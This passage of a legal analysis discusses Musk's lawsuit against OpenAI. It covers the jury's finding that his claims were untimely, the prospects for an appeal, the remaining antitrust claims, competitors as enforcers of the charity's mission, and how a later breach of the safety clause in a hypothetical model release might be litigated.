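Musk argued that OpenAI had changed gradually and that he could not have known the extent of the change until the 2023 investment. This argument has some merit. In March 2019 Altman told him that investors in the subsidiary "should never expect a profit", but no evidence suggests that Altman also told him that substantially all of the nonprofit's intellectual property was moving to the subsidiary, or how high the cap on investors' profits was.

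Musk could reasonably call the cap on investors' profits illusory because it was very high. Investors could take more than $250 billion before the nonprofit received any of the remaining profits. Microsoft's cap under the 2023 deal started at $60 billion and grew by 20% a year from 2025, so ten increases would take it to about $370 billion.

To win on timing, OpenAI only had to prove that by August 2021 Musk had known enough to investigate. His complaint in 2020 that Microsoft had captured OpenAI is hard to reconcile with the claim that he had no reason to investigate before 2023.

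Gonzalez Rogers had refused to decide before trial whether Musk sued too late, because the two sides disagreed about what he knew and when. She made it the first of eight questions on the jury's verdict form, according to MLex's *Jury will face eight questions to reach verdict* (2026). If the jurors found that he had sued too late, they would not have to answer the rest.

After a three-week trial, the nine jurors took less than two hours to agree unanimously that Musk's claims, including the one against Microsoft, were filed too late. Daily Journal's *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission* (2026) reports that his damages expert was already testifying to the judge about remedies when the verdict arrived.

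The verdict was advisory, so the final decision belonged to the judge. Both sides had agreed to this in April (Berg, 2026, *OpenAI, Musk OK With Bifurcated Trial And Advisory Jury*). The judge immediately adopted the jury's finding and dismissed the claims as untimely. She said there was "a substantial amount of evidence" for the finding (Goldman, 2026, *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit*).

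The jury therefore never decided whether Musk's gifts had created a trust or whether anyone had broken its terms. OpenAI had argued that the gifts were not specific enough to create one. Its lawyers also pointed out that the nonprofit's stake in the company was worth roughly $200 billion, according to Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring*. Steven Molo, Musk's lawyer, compared OpenAI to a museum whose gift shop had taken over and sold the Picassos. The size of the stake is good evidence against the charge that someone looted the charity, but not against the charge that it abandoned its purpose, because a charity can do that and still be rich.

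Both sides exaggerated what the verdict meant. William Savitt, OpenAI's lead trial lawyer, said it confirmed that the suit was a "hypocritical attempt to sabotage a competitor". Musk said there was "no question" that Altman and Brockman had stolen a charity. The jury made no finding about Musk's motives or the alleged theft.

### The appeal and the remaining claims

Musk promised to appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. He said the ruling would set "a precedent to loot charities", as quoted in the Washington Examiner's *Musk vows to appeal after losing case against OpenAI*. That overstates the ruling's effect. A trial court's finding about what one donor knew is not a binding precedent, and it does not shorten the ten years California's attorney general has to enforce a charitable trust.

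The Ninth Circuit does not appear to have ruled. Appeals courts rarely overturn findings of fact supported by substantial evidence, so Musk would do better to argue that the judge applied the wrong legal test for when the limitations period began. Even if he won the appeal, he would probably get a new trial on the merits, not a judgment that OpenAI had broken its promises.

The appeal may also have to wait for the rest of the case. A losing party can normally appeal only after the trial court has resolved every claim, unless the judge enters a separate judgment on some of them. Musk's antitrust claims were still pending in July 2026. Swift and Wilts (2026) reported in *Musk turns to antitrust claims over OpenAI-Microsoft alliance after charity loss* that the judge was sceptical of those claims. OpenAI also has counterclaims against Musk for unfair competition and interference with its business.

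None of these claims would enforce the mission, but they could affect whether a court hears the charity claim again. On 1 July Gonzalez Rogers appointed another federal judge as mediator, according to MLex's *US judge appoints mediator for antitrust claims in Musk dispute* (2026). If the two sides settled everything, Musk would presumably give up his appeal in return for something he valued more, such as money or commercial terms for xAI. Nobody representing the public would have to approve the settlement.

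### Whether a new breach would start a new clock

The trial concerned OpenAI's early promises and its move towards profit. The safety clause, the contract that gives the SSC its approval right, and the 2025 agreements all took effect after Musk sued. The verdict does not settle what they mean or who can enforce them.

A new breach of these duties would almost certainly have its own time limit for suing. In *Aryeh v. Canon Business Solutions* (2013), a customer accused a copier company of repeatedly overcharging him. The California Supreme Court held that each new overcharge could start a new time limit, even though the customer had known about the practice for years. By the same logic, if the company's directors ignored the safety clause when they released a model in 2027, a plaintiff would not be too late to sue just because OpenAI began pursuing profit in 2019.

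That reasoning would not revive the old claims, because a plaintiff must point to a new wrong, not just the present effects of an old one. The October 2025 restructuring is arguably a new wrong, since it was a separate transaction that replaced the capped profits with ordinary stock. But OpenAI could describe it as the last step in a change that Musk had known about since 2019.

Gradual change makes the mission harder to enforce, because a plaintiff can easily be both too early and too late. In February 2025 Gonzalez Rogers called it a "stretch" for Musk to claim irreparable harm from a conversion that had not yet happened. Fifteen months later she dismissed his case because he had waited too long. Future plaintiffs would do better to sue over a specific, recent decision than over a general drift away from the mission.

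Disclosure also has a drawback for plaintiffs. If the company's annual mission report revealed that the board had overruled its safety staff, people with standing would learn of a possible breach, but their time limit for suing would also start to run. An attorney general has much more time to sue. If the ten-year period for challenging the 2019 transfer of assets began when OpenAI announced the subsidiary, it would last until March 2029. California has little reason to reopen that transaction after accepting the 2025 restructuring, but Musk's defeat does not prevent it from doing so.

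### A competitor as the mission's enforcer

OpenAI has said from the start that Musk sued to damage a competitor. In its April 2025 counterclaims, OpenAI (2025) accused him of press attacks, "harassing legal claims" and a "sham bid" for the nonprofit's assets. Gonzalez Rogers refused to dismiss the counterclaims, according to Daily Journal's *Judge lets OpenAI countersue Musk over 'sham' bid, harassment* (2025), but her ruling only allows OpenAI to try to prove them.

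Much evidence supports OpenAI's view of Musk's motives. In February 2018 he proposed that OpenAI attach to Tesla, his car company, "as its cash cow". His original remedy would have paid him more than $100 billion. Two days before the trial he reportedly contacted OpenAI's founders about a settlement. When Brockman turned him down, Musk replied that Brockman and Altman would soon be "the most hated men in America", according to The Ringer (2026).

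Musk's companies have also sued OpenAI over matters unrelated to its mission. A different judge dismissed one of these suits in June 2026 because xAI had not shown that OpenAI induced a former engineer to steal xAI's trade secrets, according to the South China Morning Post's *US judge dismisses Musk’s xAI trade secret lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026).

Even if Musk wanted to hurt a competitor, his complaint about the charity could still be valid. Campaigners could not afford such a case, and the attorneys general preferred to negotiate. Musk could pay for years of litigation with no prospect of early profit. Without him, OpenAI's leaders would probably not have had to explain the nonprofit's history under oath.

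A competitor's interests therefore fit OpenAI's mission fairly well in finding evidence and pursuing a case, but badly in choosing a remedy and deciding whether to settle. A competitor gains from almost anything that slows OpenAI down, including delays that make nobody safer, and it can drop the case when it gets a better offer. A court can reduce the first problem by sending any money to charity and ordering only changes that serve the mission, but it has less control over a private settlement.

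Jurors may also distrust a plaintiff who competes with the defendant. Musk had to persuade nine jurors that he had not understood a business he followed closely, and his rivalry with OpenAI gave them a reason to doubt him. Nobody knows whether this affected the verdict, since the evidence on timing was strong enough to explain it.

### What the case revealed about OpenAI's leaders

The case produced evidence about the financial interests of people who ran the nonprofit. Brockman, who was on its board until 2023, testified that his stake in OpenAI was worth about $30 billion, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). In private notes from 2017, he asked himself, "Financially, what will take me to $1B?"

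In other notes from that year about the promises to Musk, Brockman wrote that it would be "wrong to steal the non-profit from him" and convert it without him, and called doing so "pretty morally bankrupt". He also wrote that if OpenAI became a business three months after promising to remain a nonprofit, "then it was a lie". The judge thought a jury could read these notes as evidence of an intent to deceive, although they were Brockman's private thoughts during a struggle for control and OpenAI did not create its for-profit subsidiary until 2019.

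A document about the nonprofit's control may be more relevant today. In February 2022 Altman shared restructuring plans with Microsoft, partly to "remove" the nonprofit "from formal control to mitigate private benefit risk". Private benefit is a tax-law term for using a charity to enrich private people. OpenAI did not publicly propose ending the nonprofit's control until December 2024, almost three years later.

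An attorney general could use this history to argue that the dual directors should not police the company alone, but it would be weaker evidence about any particular decision. Brockman is no longer a director, and a court judging a model released in 2027 would want to know what the board considered that year. Kolter's and Taylor's testimony about how safety oversight works now is more useful there than Brockman's notes.

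### Musk in the release example

Musk's status as a donor would not help him in the release example. He said he gave on the conditions that OpenAI remain a nonprofit and share its technology, and releasing a model too early breaks neither. He could cite the founders' agreement that safety should be "a first-class requirement", but he would have to prove that this was a condition of his gifts and not just a shared aim. At least his claim would not be too late, because the release would be a new event.

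Competitors, unlike donors, may also be able to sue for false advertising. Federal law lets businesses sue when a rival's false statements cost them sales, and the postponed part of Musk's case includes such a claim. If the company had advertised the new model as fully tested while hiding its safety staff's advice, a competitor that lost customers could bring a similar claim.

Such a suit could reveal the staff's warning, because the competitor could demand internal documents as evidence. But a court would most likely order the company to correct its advertising or pay the competitor, and would leave the model on the market. In the release example, the most obvious plaintiff is the competitor that was about to launch its own model. That competitor would have wanted the company to delay its release no matter how safe the company's model was.
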